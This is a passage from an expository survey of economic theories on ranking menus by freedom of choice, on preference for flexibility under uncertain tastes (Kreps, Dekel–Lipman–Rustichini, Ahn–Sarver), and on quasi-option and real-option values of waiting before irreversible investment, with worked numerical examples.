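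With this repair, the rule can rank menus in a circle. Suppose one menu has three old cars, another has a train and a ferry, and the last has only a new car. Everyone prefers the new car to any of the old ones, but otherwise each vehicle would be somebody's first choice. The old cars beat the train and the ferry by three to two, and the train and the ferry beat the new car by two to one. But the new car beats the old cars by one to nil, because everyone would strike out the old ones. *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, by Puppe and Xu, gives the original version of this example for a closely related rule, which pools the two menus and counts how many of the items that somebody would choose come from each.

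Counting reasonable choices doesn't solve the problem of near-duplicates either. If one reasonable person would pick the blue car and another the red one, both cars count in full.

### Measuring range and diversity

The obvious remedy for near-duplicates is to measure how much the items differ. In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu sorted similar items into groups and counted the groups. The two cars then count as one, while a train and a car count as two. Van Hees objects that this treats similarity as all or nothing. A blue train and a red bus form two groups, but so do a blue train and a glass of red wine, even though they differ far more.

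Klemisch-Ahlert instead places the items in a space and judges freedom by the range they span. On a line, the range is the interval between the two most extreme items. With several dimensions, it is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the items. A new item adds freedom only if it falls outside this shape. One reason is that a person who chooses repeatedly can produce an average of the items, so an item in the middle adds little.

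Klemisch-Ahlert applies this to free speech and argues that what matters most is how extreme the permitted opinions may be. Van Hees finds the result odd. On a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), a country that permits only 0 and 10 would offer as much freedom of speech as one that permits every opinion, and more than one that permits everything from 0 to 9. Klemisch-Ahlert also considers using both number and range. If a menu must be at least as good on both to rank at least as high, neither {0, 10} nor the ten opinions from 0 to 9 ranks above the other. If one criterion takes priority instead, {0, 10} ranks higher when range comes first and lower when number does.

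Van Hees tried to keep Pattanaik and Xu's framework by making independence depend on distance. If two menus tie, the one farther from a new item should gain more from it. If one menu is already ahead and is at least as far from the new item, it should stay ahead. These seemingly modest conditions fail even for holidays of one, two, three and four weeks, if the distance from a menu to an item is measured from the nearest item on the menu.

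{1} and {4} tie by the no-choice axiom. Adding the three-week holiday to both puts {1, 3} ahead of {3, 4}, because that holiday is two weeks away from {1} and one week away from {4}. The two-week holiday is one week away from each of these menus, so adding it next leaves {1, 2, 3} ahead of {2, 3, 4}. Adding the two-week holiday first instead puts {2, 4} ahead of {1, 2}, because that holiday is farther from {4} than from {1}. The three-week holiday is one week away from each of these menus, so adding it next leaves {2, 3, 4} ahead of {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts the first result. Using the farthest item instead of the nearest also leads to a contradiction.

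Van Hees cites Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe's theory of diversity as an approach that does give positive results. It assigns weights to attributes rather than to distances, and a menu's diversity is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its items has. If "car" and "train" each have a weight of 1, and "red" and "blue" each have a weight of 0.1, then a blue car alone and a blue train alone both score 1.1. Adding a red car raises the first menu to 1.2 and the second to 2.2. These scores give the answer that Pattanaik and Xu wanted and keep the tie between single items, but someone has to choose the attributes and their weights.

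### Whether bad options count as freedom

The political philosopher Ian Carter rejects the idea that a measure of freedom should depend on how good the options are. He argues that freedom has value apart from the value of the particular options it includes. People often don't know which options will turn out to matter, so they can have reason to want more freedom without being able to say what they want it for. Van Hees notes that Carter's 1999 study of freedom also argues against the view that a person's freedom depends on how diverse their options are.

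This does not make Carter a supporter of Pattanaik and Xu's count. According to *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, Carter holds that work in this tradition measures freedom of choice, which differs from freedom.

Van Hees argues that preferences matter for the *value* of a person's freedom but aren't needed to say how much freedom the person has. On this view, being allowed to hop home, as in Sen's example, is a freedom of little value.

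Some evidence suggests that most people use the word this way. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023), in *Freedom Counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare pairs of menus, both for the freedom they offer and for how well off they leave a person. The published version reports that a large majority ranked menus by size when judging freedom, but used a variety of rules when judging welfare. This makes it harder to dismiss counting as a misuse of the word "freedom", though a survey can't show that a count is the right measure.

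### From the best item to the number of items

Foster found a single rule that includes both the economist's usual measure and Pattanaik and Xu's count as extreme cases. Suppose nobody yet knows which of several preference orderings $R_1, \dots, R_m$ the person will have when the time comes to choose. (The economist David Kreps had already studied choices of this kind.) Say that a menu covers an item if, under *every* one of these orderings, something on the menu is at least as good as that item. The set of covered items is:

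$$D(A) = \{\, y \in X : \text{for every } R_j \text{ there is an } x \in A \text{ with } x \, R_j \, y \,\}$$

Foster measures freedom by the number of items in $D(A)$. An item that is not on the menu still counts if the person would never be worse off without it.

Of the four ways of getting home, we might know that the person prefers walking to cycling, cycling to the bus, and the bus to hopping. We might know only that hopping comes last, and the other three could be in any order. Or we might know nothing about their preferences, so every ordering is possible.

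| Menu | Preferences known | Only hopping known to be last | Every ordering possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| {hop} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {walk} | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| {walk, hop} | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| {cycle, bus} | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| {cycle, bus, hop} | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With one known ordering, a menu covers everything that is no better than its best item, so the rule ranks menus by their best items. Walking alone then beats the other three options together. As more orderings become possible, a menu covers fewer items outside it. If the set contains every logically possible ordering of $X$, a menu covers only its own items, because any item left off the menu comes first in some ordering. The score is then $|A|$, as in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. The middle column is closest to what Sen wanted, since walking beats hopping there and adding hopping to a better option makes no difference.

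Foster's rule handles the two cars less well. Suppose nobody cares about colour, and some people prefer cars while others prefer the train. Then {train, red car} covers all three vehicles and {blue car, red car} only two, which seems right. But a blue car alone scores 2, because it covers both cars, while the train alone scores 1. The car scores higher only because $X$ happens to include it in two colours.

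Kenneth Arrow also argued in 1995 that freedom depends on having many possible preferences, but wanted a measure that could compare any two menus. Arrow gave each possible ordering a utility function $u_j$ and a probability $p_j$, and measured a menu by the expected utility of its best item:

$$U(A) = \sum_j p_j \max_{x \in A} u_j(x)$$

If one utility function has probability 1, this again ranks menus by their best items. Foster shows that it ranks them by size if every logically possible ordering of $X$ is included, all orderings are equally likely, and an item's utility under each ordering is the number of items in $X$ that it is at least as good as, counting itself. These conditions treat all items alike, so two menus of the same size have the same expected utility. Adding an item always raises a menu's expected utility, because the new item is the best under some orderings.

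Even with equal probabilities, if the orderings that favour walking came with much larger utilities than the rest, a menu that includes walking would score higher than a menu of the same size without it.

If one leaves out orderings with ties, the value is easy to calculate. With $N$ items in $X$, the utilities under each ordering are the whole numbers from 1 to $N$, and the best of $n$ items has an average utility of:

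$$U(A) = \frac{n}{n+1}\,(N+1)$$

For the four ways of getting home, this gives 2.5 for one item, 3.33 for two, 3.75 for three and 4 for all four. The formula is $N+1$ times the one for the best of $n$ random values in the corridor example, so each extra item again adds less than the one before.

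## Choosing a menu before one's tastes are known

A diner who books a restaurant months ahead picks a menu now and a dish later. The diner may not yet know which dish they will want, which is a reason to prefer a restaurant that offers more dishes. Foster and Arrow started with a list of possible preferences and worked out what each menu was worth. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, instead started with a person's ranking of menus and worked out the uncertain tastes that could explain it.

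The economist Tjalling Koopmans had raised the problem earlier. In *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, a discussion paper that became a book chapter in 1964, Koopmans (1962) tried to formalize the idea. In the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans describes a person who wants to stay flexible about later preferences, whether between different goods at the same date or between the same goods spread differently over time.

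### Steak, chicken and soup

Suppose the diner expects to have one of two tastes on the night, each equally likely. Under the first, steak is worth 10, chicken 4 and soup 7. Under the second, steak is worth 2, chicken 8 and soup 7. The diner will know their taste before ordering, so by Arrow's measure a menu is worth the average of its best dish's value under each taste.

| Menu | Best under first taste | Best under second taste | Value of menu |
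|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Chicken | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Soup | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Steak, chicken | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Steak, soup | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Chicken, soup | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| All three | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The three menus with two dishes have the same option count, but their values range from 7.5 to 9. Adding soup to the menu of steak and chicken raises the count but not the value, because soup is never the best of the three. Soup would still be the best choice if the menu could have only one dish.

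This diner also violates Pattanaik and Xu's independence axiom. The diner prefers a menu of only soup to one of only steak, but prefers a menu of steak and chicken to one of soup and chicken, because the value of adding a dish depends on which tastes the other dishes already satisfy.

### Kreps's two axioms

Kreps assumed that the person can compare any two menus, that the comparisons are transitive, and that two further conditions hold. One is that a larger menu is never worse:

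$$A \supseteq B \;\Rightarrow\; A \succsim B$$

The other is that if adding $B$ to $A$ gains nothing, it still gains nothing once $C$ is also there:

$$A \sim A \cup B \;\Rightarrow\; A \cup C \sim A \cup B \cup C$$

If adding soup to a menu of steak and chicken is worth nothing, then adding it to a menu of steak, chicken and fish is also worth nothing. Someone who thinks that a proper restaurant offers at least three dishes could violate this condition. Adding chicken to a menu of only steak might be worth nothing to them, while adding it to a menu of steak and soup brings the number of dishes up to three.

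Both axioms allow a diner to strictly prefer a menu of steak and chicken to a menu with either dish alone. A diner who already knew their taste would rank each menu by its best dish, so Kreps took a strict preference for the pair as a sign that the diner is uncertain about their taste.

The theorem is that, for a finite set of items, a ranking satisfies these conditions exactly when there is a set of tastes $S$ and a utility $U(x,s)$ for each item under each taste such that the person ranks menus by:

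$$V(A) = \sum_{s \in S} \max_{x \in A} U(x,s)$$

The formula has no separate probabilities, but the utilities can include them. Halving every number in the steak example and adding up gives the values in the table.

### Why the axioms give a sum over tastes

The formula implies the axioms. Adding items to a menu cannot make its best item worse under any taste. If adding $B$ to $A$ gains nothing, then under every taste $A$ must already have an item at least as good as the best in $B$, which remains true after $C$ is added.

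For the other direction, one can build the tastes from the ranking. A menu covers a dish if adding that dish doesn't improve the menu. By the second axiom, adding all the covered dishes, one after another, doesn't improve it either. A menu is full if it already contains every dish it covers. In the example, the menu of steak and chicken is not full, because it covers soup. The full menus are the three single dishes, steak with soup, chicken with soup, and all three dishes.

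We can define one taste for each full menu except the largest. A person with that taste places no value on the dishes on the full menu and likes all other dishes equally. Under that taste, a menu scores points only if it has at least one dish that is not on the full menu.

The remaining step is to decide how many points each taste carries. A menu loses the points of every full menu that contains it. One of these is the menu's own extension, which is the menu plus everything it covers, and all the others rank strictly higher. One can therefore assign points from the top of the ranking down. When one reaches a menu, the losses from higher menus are already fixed, so one can choose the points for its extension so that the menu's total loss equals that of any menu it ties with and exceeds that of any menu above it.

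For the diner, this procedure can give the following five tastes:

| Invented taste | Steak | Chicken | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only chicken will do | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only steak will do | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything but soup | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anything but steak | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Anything but chicken | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Each menu's total is the sum of its best scores under the five tastes. The total is 11 for all three dishes, 11 for steak and chicken, 10 for steak and soup, 9 for chicken and soup, 7 for soup alone, and 6 for either steak or chicken alone. These totals rank the menus in the same order as before, including ties, although none of the five tastes is one of the diner's original two.

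### Using lotteries to identify the tastes

A ranking of menus can show that a person is uncertain without showing what they are uncertain about. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives the example of a person who ranks menus by size, always preferring the longer one. That ranking satisfies Kreps's axioms, and quite different sets of tastes can produce it.

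For example, there might be three possible tastes, each with a different favourite dish worth 2 and the other two dishes worth 1. Menus of one, two and three dishes then score 4, 5 and 6. Or the dishes might be worth 3, 2 and 1, in the order steak, soup, chicken for the first taste, chicken, steak, soup for the second, and soup, chicken, steak for the third. The scores are then 6, 8 and 9. The diner ranks the menus the same way in both cases, even though every taste in the first case has two dishes tied and the second case has no ties.

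Dekel and colleagues separate such cases by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose one menu offers steak or a coin toss between chicken and soup, and a second menu adds a coin toss between steak and chicken. With the first set of tastes, the extra toss is never better than both of the other entries, so it adds nothing. With the second set, it is worth having when chicken is worth 3, steak 2 and soup 1, because it is then worth 2.5 on average and the other two entries are worth 2 each.

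With enough comparisons of this kind, only one set of tastes fits, provided that under every taste the person judges a lottery by its average utility. The main condition on the ranking, a mild one, is that the person must not care whether a menu also offers a random choice among its entries. Dekel and colleagues concede that lotteries over food are artificial, but reply that a dish named on a menu is already something of a gamble on spices, texture and temperature.

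Their theory also covers people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, for instance to avoid temptation. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) corrected two of its three main results in a later paper with the same title. They gave examples in which the original axioms were too weak and supplied stronger ones.

### Separating tastes from probabilities

Lotteries identify the tastes but not how likely each one is. Sadowski (2013) explains why in *Contingent preference for flexibility*. Changing a taste's probability and rescaling its utilities to compensate leaves the value of every menu unchanged. In the steak example, suppose the first taste has a probability of 1/5 instead of 1/2, and its utilities are multiplied by 2.5, so that steak is worth 25. The second then has a probability of 4/5, and its utilities are multiplied by 5/8. The menu of steak and soup is still worth 8.5. But given all three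 dishes, the diner now orders steak on one night in five rather than one in two, and nobody could tell which to expect from the diner's ranking of menus alone.

One approach lets the menu depend on public events. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to infer a person's probabilities from their choices among bets. Nehring's *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (1999) brought preference for flexibility into that setting by studying "opportunity acts", in which the menu a person gets depends on what happens. Sadowski's *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (2009), an early draft of the 2013 paper, lists Nehring's model among those that still cannot separate tastes from probabilities. Sadowski separates them using events that change how likely each taste is.

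The draft's example is a retailer who signs a contract with a supplier before knowing whether demand will be high or low. The contract can leave the retailer a choice of quantities, and that choice can depend on a public index of consumer confidence. Suppose the retailer thinks high demand has a probability of 2/3 when confidence is high and 1/3 when it is low. Anyone who wants to rescale must multiply the probability of high demand by some factor $r_h$ and that of low demand by some factor $r_l$, and use the same factors whatever the level of confidence. The probabilities must still add up to 1 in both cases:

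$$\tfrac{2}{3} r_h + \tfrac{1}{3} r_l = 1, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3} r_h + \tfrac{2}{3} r_l = 1$$

The only solution is $r_h = r_l = 1$, so only the original probabilities fit. If the retailer could learn nothing about demand from confidence, the two equations would be the same and rescaling would work again. In general, the probabilities are unique only if the public events produce at least as many independent sets of beliefs as there are tastes.

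This method assumes that the news changes only the probabilities of the tastes, not the utilities. Sadowski proves that this assumption places no restriction on how people choose between contracts. The model therefore applies widely, but those choices can never show the assumption to be false. If a retailer's profits at a given level of demand did depend on confidence, the method could return the wrong probabilities.

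Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, instead use what the person later picks from the menu. If the diner orders steak half the time and chicken the other half, each taste has a probability of 1/2. Once the probabilities are known, the ranking of menus shows how much more a dish matters under one taste than under another. Both kinds of evidence are needed because the orders show how often the diner wants steak but not how much they would mind its absence.

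Two axioms connect the stages. If adding a dish makes the menu strictly better, the diner must sometimes order it. If the diner sometimes orders a dish, adding it must have made the menu strictly better, unless the order only broke a tie. To exclude ties, Ahn and Sarver apply the second axiom only when the diner would still sometimes choose the dish after any slight change to it and to the alternatives. If each stage separately meets the usual conditions, both axioms hold exactly when the tastes and probabilities that explain the choice of menu also explain the choice of dish.

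A person who satisfies only the second axiom may pay for a menu with extra dishes they never order. Ahn and Sarver suggest that such a person values freedom of choice for its own sake, which is the assumption behind Pattanaik and Xu's ranking. The person might instead be wrong about their future tastes, and these choices alone would not show which explanation is right.

All of these models end after a single choice from the menu. Krishna and Sadowski extend the approach to repeated decisions such as how much to save, where each choice affects the options available later.

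### Paying for a flexible contract

Kahn and Lehmann, in *Modeling Choice Among Assortments*, ran two laboratory experiments on a model of shoppers who are unsure of their future preferences. Dean and McNeill (2014) tested the theory more directly in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*. They hired 239 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. A low contract paid $0.20 for 20 correct sums, a high contract paid $0.40 for 50, and a flexible contract offered both targets, so its menu was the union of the other two.

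Participants first worked under each contract for up to 15 minutes, in random order. They then chose between pairs of contracts with various side payments, and the experimenters put one of these choices into effect for a final session. A participant who gave up at least one cent to have the flexible contract rather than another counted as strictly preferring it.

Dean and McNeill excluded 115 people whose answers suggested carelessness, such as those who turned down a side payment larger than anything the contracts could earn. Of the other 124, 35% strictly preferred the flexible contract to both alternatives, compared with the 17% expected if participants had picked at random among all transitive rankings. Only 6% preferred a smaller menu. Among all participants, including those excluded, 43% strictly preferred the flexible contract, so the exclusions did not create the result. When the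 low target varied between 5 and 20 sums, 48% of the 124 preferred flexibility in at least one version.

People were also more likely to use a target if they would pay to have it, which fits Ahn and Sarver's first axiom. Under the flexible contract, 37% of those who would pay to have the low target stopped there, compared with 9% of the rest. For the high target, the figures were 77% and 42%. The evidence for the second axiom was somewhat weaker. Leaving out people who were indifferent among all the contracts, 96% of those who used the low target would pay to have it, but only 83% of those who used the high target would.

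These comparisons are between groups of people. Each participant did only one assigned session under the flexible contract, so the study could not show whether the same person wanted 20 sums on one occasion and 50 on another. Participants also did the assigned work before answering the questions about contracts, so some may have paid for whichever target they had just used.

Dean and McNeill found little sign that people wanted the low target as insurance against running out of time. Someone used more than 85% of the time without finishing 50 sums in only 13 of 248 relevant sessions. Participants who had worked too slowly to finish 50 preferred flexibility less often (17% against 39%), though this difference could be due to chance.

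A further treatment, with 149 new participants, deliberately added uncertainty. The high target was 30 sums, 70 sums, or one of the two decided by a coin toss after participants chose a contract but before they started work. Of the 61 participants who passed the checks, 41% preferred flexibility when the target was random, compared with 23% when it was 30 and 16% when it was 70. People evidently value flexibility more when they face more uncertainty. But here they were uncertain about the job, so someone who knew their own tastes perfectly would have the same reason to want both targets available.

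In *Beliefs about Choice Reversals*, Coutts and Toussaert (2025) designed an experiment to measure each participant's uncertainty about their later choices. Participants state how likely they are to choose each of ten amounts of work a week later. They can then pay £0.01 for each option they add to an empty menu, or for each one they remove from a full menu. Coutts and Toussaert planned for 1,000 participants, and their registry entry listed no results at its last update in September 2025.

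People who change their plans often look inconsistent when they may only have been uncertain. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) study people who choose in advance and then choose again after learning something new. They show that when preferences have a single peak, the revisions prove inconsistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one, which is rare.

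### Tastes that nobody foresaw

In 1992 Kreps reinterpreted the model as an account of unforeseen contingencies. A firm cannot list everything that might happen over a ten-year contract. It may still know that some of its options could turn out much better or worse than they look, and so want to keep several open. The tastes in the formula then stand for ways the firm might come to value its options, whatever events bring them about.

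An unforeseen event is different from an event given zero probability. In their survey *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) distinguish the two by noting that even an uninformative remark, such as "this might or might not happen", can change the decision of someone who had not thought of the event. They also argue that treating unanticipated events as having zero probability would miss one advantage of short contracts, which is that the near future is easier to anticipate. Parties who gave these events zero probability would see no cost in leaving them out of a long contract. They concluded that it was too early to say that anyone had found a convincing model.

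An objection to Kreps's reading is that the person in the formula foresees too much. They may not know which events could occur, but they act as if they had a complete list of the ways they might feel about the results. Dekel and colleagues ask whether such a person really faces unforeseen contingencies, and remain agnostic. The person may actually have this list in mind, or the list may only be a way to describe the choices of someone who doesn't.

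Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that if everyone knows all the possible payoffs, it does not matter for a contract that they cannot describe the physical events behind them. Dekel and colleagues point out that this argument seems to require people to actually know the possible payoffs, not just behave as if they did.

A ranking of menus cannot reveal a taste the person never considered. If the diner expects only the first taste, they will see no value in adding chicken to a menu with steak, and their ranking will look like that of someone with no uncertainty. Ahn and Sarver show that the person's later orders can reveal such a taste. Someone who satisfies Ahn and Sarver's first axiom but not their second sometimes picks dishes that they saw no reason to have on the menu. One can then describe this person as having overlooked some tastes entirely while judging the relative chances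 of the others correctly.

That description leaves out people who suspect they have missed something but cannot say what. Kochov (2018), in *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies*, considers people who know they are unaware of some things, and uses their choices over time to distinguish events they did not foresee from events whose likelihood is merely unclear to them.

Ahn and Sarver acknowledge that their test is difficult to apply in practice. It takes many observations to establish how a person ranks menus and what they order, and the person will probably notice an overlooked taste before the observations are complete. After ordering chicken once, the diner may well want it on the menu next time.

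## The value of waiting before an irreversible investment

A planner who floods a canyon cannot undo it. Economists who study irreversible choices use the term "option value" in more than one sense. The oldest comes from *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods* (Weisbrod, 1964), which considered national parks, hospitals and urban transit. People use these services rarely and unpredictably, and restoring them after they close is costly or impossible. Someone who may never visit a park might still pay something to keep it open. Entrance fees do not collect that money, so a private owner might close a park that is worth keeping. Weisbrod argued that this may justify a subsidy or public ownership.

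Later economists defined this quantity precisely. A person's option price is the most they would pay now to keep the park available, whether or not they visit. Their option value is the option price minus the benefit they can expect on average. According to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, this difference arises when people are risk-averse, and it can be positive or negative.

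A risk-averse person may pay more or less than the average benefit to keep a service available, depending on what the service does for them. Suppose they have an even chance of needing a hospital that would spare them a loss of 100. Paying to keep it open works like insurance, so they would pay more than the average benefit of 50. Suppose instead that they have an even chance of wanting to visit a park, and the visit would add 100 to what they already have. Paying in advance to keep the park open is a gamble, so they would pay less than 50.

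### Developing a wild valley

Another kind of option value comes from learning, and it exists even for people who are indifferent to risk. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972) compared preserving Hells Canyon with developing it by adding up the expected net benefits of each. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that replacing uncertain benefits with their averages in such comparisons leads to too many irreversible decisions if the planner could learn more before deciding. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

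Suppose a planner can develop a wild valley now or later, and development is permanent. Development pays 50 in each of two periods. Preservation pays 30 now and, with equal chance, either 100 or nothing later. It might pay 100 if, for example, a plant in the valley yields a useful drug. The planner does not discount the future and wants the highest expected total.

| Plan | Total if preservation later pays 100 | Total if it later pays 0 | Average |
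|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preserve now and later | 130 | 30 | 80 |
| Preserve now, develop later | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Preserve now, learn, then choose | 130 | 80 | 105 |

Developing the valley now is worth 100. If the planner has to fix the valley's later use today, preserving it now is worth only 80, so developing is better. If the planner will learn what preservation is worth before choosing the later use, preserving it now is worth 105, so preserving is better. The increase of 25 is the quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open because the planner can learn before making it.

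A planner who has preserved the valley has the same two options in the second period with or without the news, preserving it or developing it, so an option count does not reflect the 25. Similarly, the restaurant menu of steak and chicken was worth 9 to a diner who would know their taste before ordering, but it is worth only 6 to one who has to order in advance.

In general, let $\theta$ be whatever the planner does not yet know, and let $B_0(\theta)$ and $B_1(\theta)$ be the later benefits of a preserved and a developed valley. Then:

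$$QOV = E\big[\max\{B_0(\theta), B_1(\theta)\}\big] - \max\big\{E[B_0(\theta)],\, E[B_1(\theta)]\big\}$$

The first term is the average value of making the better choice in each case, which is 75 for the valley. The second is the value of the single choice that is better on average, which is 50. Quasi-option value is never negative, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it. It is zero if no possible news would change the decision, as when preservation will later be worth either 100 or 60.

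Even useful news may not be worth waiting for. If the planner waits, the valley yields 30 in this period instead of 50, a loss of 20. If preservation will later yield 60 or 40, quasi-option value is only 5, so the planner should develop the valley at once.

The 25 comes entirely from the case in which the planner would regret having developed the valley, a loss of 50 with a probability of 1/2. How badly preservation might turn out in the other case makes no difference, because a planner who had waited would then develop the valley. Waiting would still be worth 105 even if preserving the valley later cost 1,000 instead of paying nothing.

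*Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) describes a definition of flexibility by Jones and Ostroy that connects this work to the reachable set. One position is at least as flexible as another if, at any given cost and in any circumstances, the agent can move from it to every position that is reachable from the other. The preserved valley is more flexible because it can stay wild or be developed, while the developed valley can only stay developed. Because the definition includes cost, it also covers partial reversals, such as replanting a forest. It compares which positions are reachable rather than how many, so it does not rank two positions if each leads somewhere that the other does not. It also does not measure what the extra flexibility is worth, and without the news the preserved valley is worth 20 less despite being more flexible.

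A partly hypothetical example in Fisher and Hanemann (1989), *Option Value*, illustrates how one might estimate these quantities. Researchers had found a perennial relative of corn in remote mountains in the Mexican state of Jalisco. Breeding it with ordinary corn might make corn cheaper to grow in the United States, but development could have destroyed the plant's habitat first. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance of any benefit and a maximum benefit of $6.82 billion. Under these assumptions, future development had a much higher expected value than preservation, $3.11 billion against $0.76 billion, but the quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion. A planner who ignored learning would develop the land if doing so had any advantage in the present period, while one who took learning into account would require an advantage of more than $0.328 billion.

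### A firm's option to wait

Firms face a similar choice when they build a factory or open a mine. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that most investment spending is largely irreversible but that firms can often delay it while they learn about prices and costs. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring the project exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. In the valley, the cost of deferring is 20 and the expected value of the information is 25, so it is better to wait.

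The finance economist Stewart Myers coined the term "real options" in the 1970s. A call option is the right, without the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A real option is a similar right to make a costly and hard-to-reverse investment later, such as building a factory. The cost of the factory corresponds to the fixed price, and the factory to the share. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel worked out the value of such an option in their 1986 article "The Value of Waiting to Invest", and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* brought the approach to a wide audience.

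In the standard model, a firm can pay a fixed cost $I$ at any time, with no deadline, to get a project currently worth $V$. The project's value rises and falls by random percentages, with a yearly volatility of $\sigma$. The interest rate is $r$. Each year the project pays its owner a share $\delta$ of its value, which the firm misses while it waits. The firm is either indifferent to risk or able to hedge it in financial markets, so it can treat $V$ as growing at an average rate of $r - \delta$.

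The firm's best plan is to invest when $V$ first reaches some trigger $V^*$. It then gains $V^* - I$, but it does not know when this will happen, so it needs an average discount for the wait. A rise from 100 to 200 is the same percentage change as a rise from 200 to 400, so it carries the same discount, and the discounts for successive rises multiply. The discount must therefore be a power of $V/V^*$, and before the firm invests the opportunity is worth:

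$$F(V) = (V^* - I)\left(\frac{V}{V^*}\right)^{\beta}$$

A higher trigger means a larger gain but a longer wait. To find the best trigger, one sets the derivative with respect to $V^*$ to zero. This gives $V^* = \beta(V^* - I)$, which rearranges to:

$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta - 1}\, I$$

The remaining unknown is $\beta$. For the discount to be right, the value of the opportunity must grow at the interest rate on average while the firm waits. The average growth rate of $V^\beta$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1) + (r-\delta)\beta$. Setting this equal to $r$ and taking the positive solution gives:

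$$\beta = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

In a standard case, the interest and payout rates are both 4% and volatility is 20%, so $\sigma^2$ is 0.04. The terms in $r - \delta$ vanish, and $\beta = 1/2 + \sqrt{1/4 + 2} = 2$. The firm should therefore wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

One can check this by trying other triggers. Suppose the project costs 100 and is now worth 100. If the firm plans to invest at 150, the opportunity is worth $50 \times (100/150)^2$, or about 22.2. At a trigger of 200 it is worth $100 \times (100/200)^2 = 25$, and at 300 it is worth about 22.2 again. A firm that followed the usual rule of investing as soon as the project is worth more than it costs would gain almost nothing here and give up an opportunity worth 25.

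The multiple depends strongly on volatility. With both rates still at 4%:

| Volatility | β | Required value as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 1.57 | 2.76 |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 |

The firm has the same two options at every volatility in the table, to invest or to wait, but how much it might regret investing changes with volatility. The multiple also depends on the payouts the firm misses by waiting. If the payout rate is 8% and volatility is 20%, the multiple falls to 1.39. If the payout rate is zero, $\beta$ is 1 and the firm never invests, because waiting costs it nothing.

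These figures are less exact than they look. Borison (2003) points out in *Real Options Analysis* that the methods for valuing real options rest on assumptions that are often unstated, differ widely and sometimes contradict one another. The model above, for instance, assumes that the firm knows the volatility and that the volatility never changes.

### Twenty-five or five

Dixit and Pindyck measured the option to wait differently from Arrow, Fisher and Henry. They took the value of the opportunity, including the chance to wait and learn, and subtracted its value if the firm had to decide now or never. For the valley, that is 105 minus 100, so their option value is 5 rather than 25.

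Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two measures are equivalent. He writes each measure as a difference between two maxima and cancels the terms they appear to share. The cancellation is valid only if preserving the valley is the better choice in both maxima. In the example, a planner who cannot learn would develop the valley, so Fisher's definition of the Dixit–Pindyck value gives 5, while the formula at the end of his proof gives 25.

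Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, identified flaws in the proof and split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and the pure postponement value. The pure postponement value is what the planner would gain or lose by waiting if there were nothing to learn. Here it is 80 − 100 = −20, and adding it to the quasi-option value of 25 gives a Dixit–Pindyck value of 5.

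Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) argued in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* that both sides were partly right. They traced the dispute to different assumptions about what the planner would do without the news. If development paid only 20 in the first period, developing now would be worth 70. The planner would then preserve the valley even without learning anything, and both measures would be 25.

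Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, had already distinguished quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. For a planner who is free to develop the valley now, the prospect of news raises the best available average payoff from 100 to 105, a gain of 5. Quasi-option value is larger, at 25, because it measures what the news is worth if the planner preserves the valley. If the first-period payoff of development rose to 500, the planner should not wait. The news would then be worth nothing to the planner and the Dixit–Pindyck value would be zero, but the quasi-option value would still be 25.

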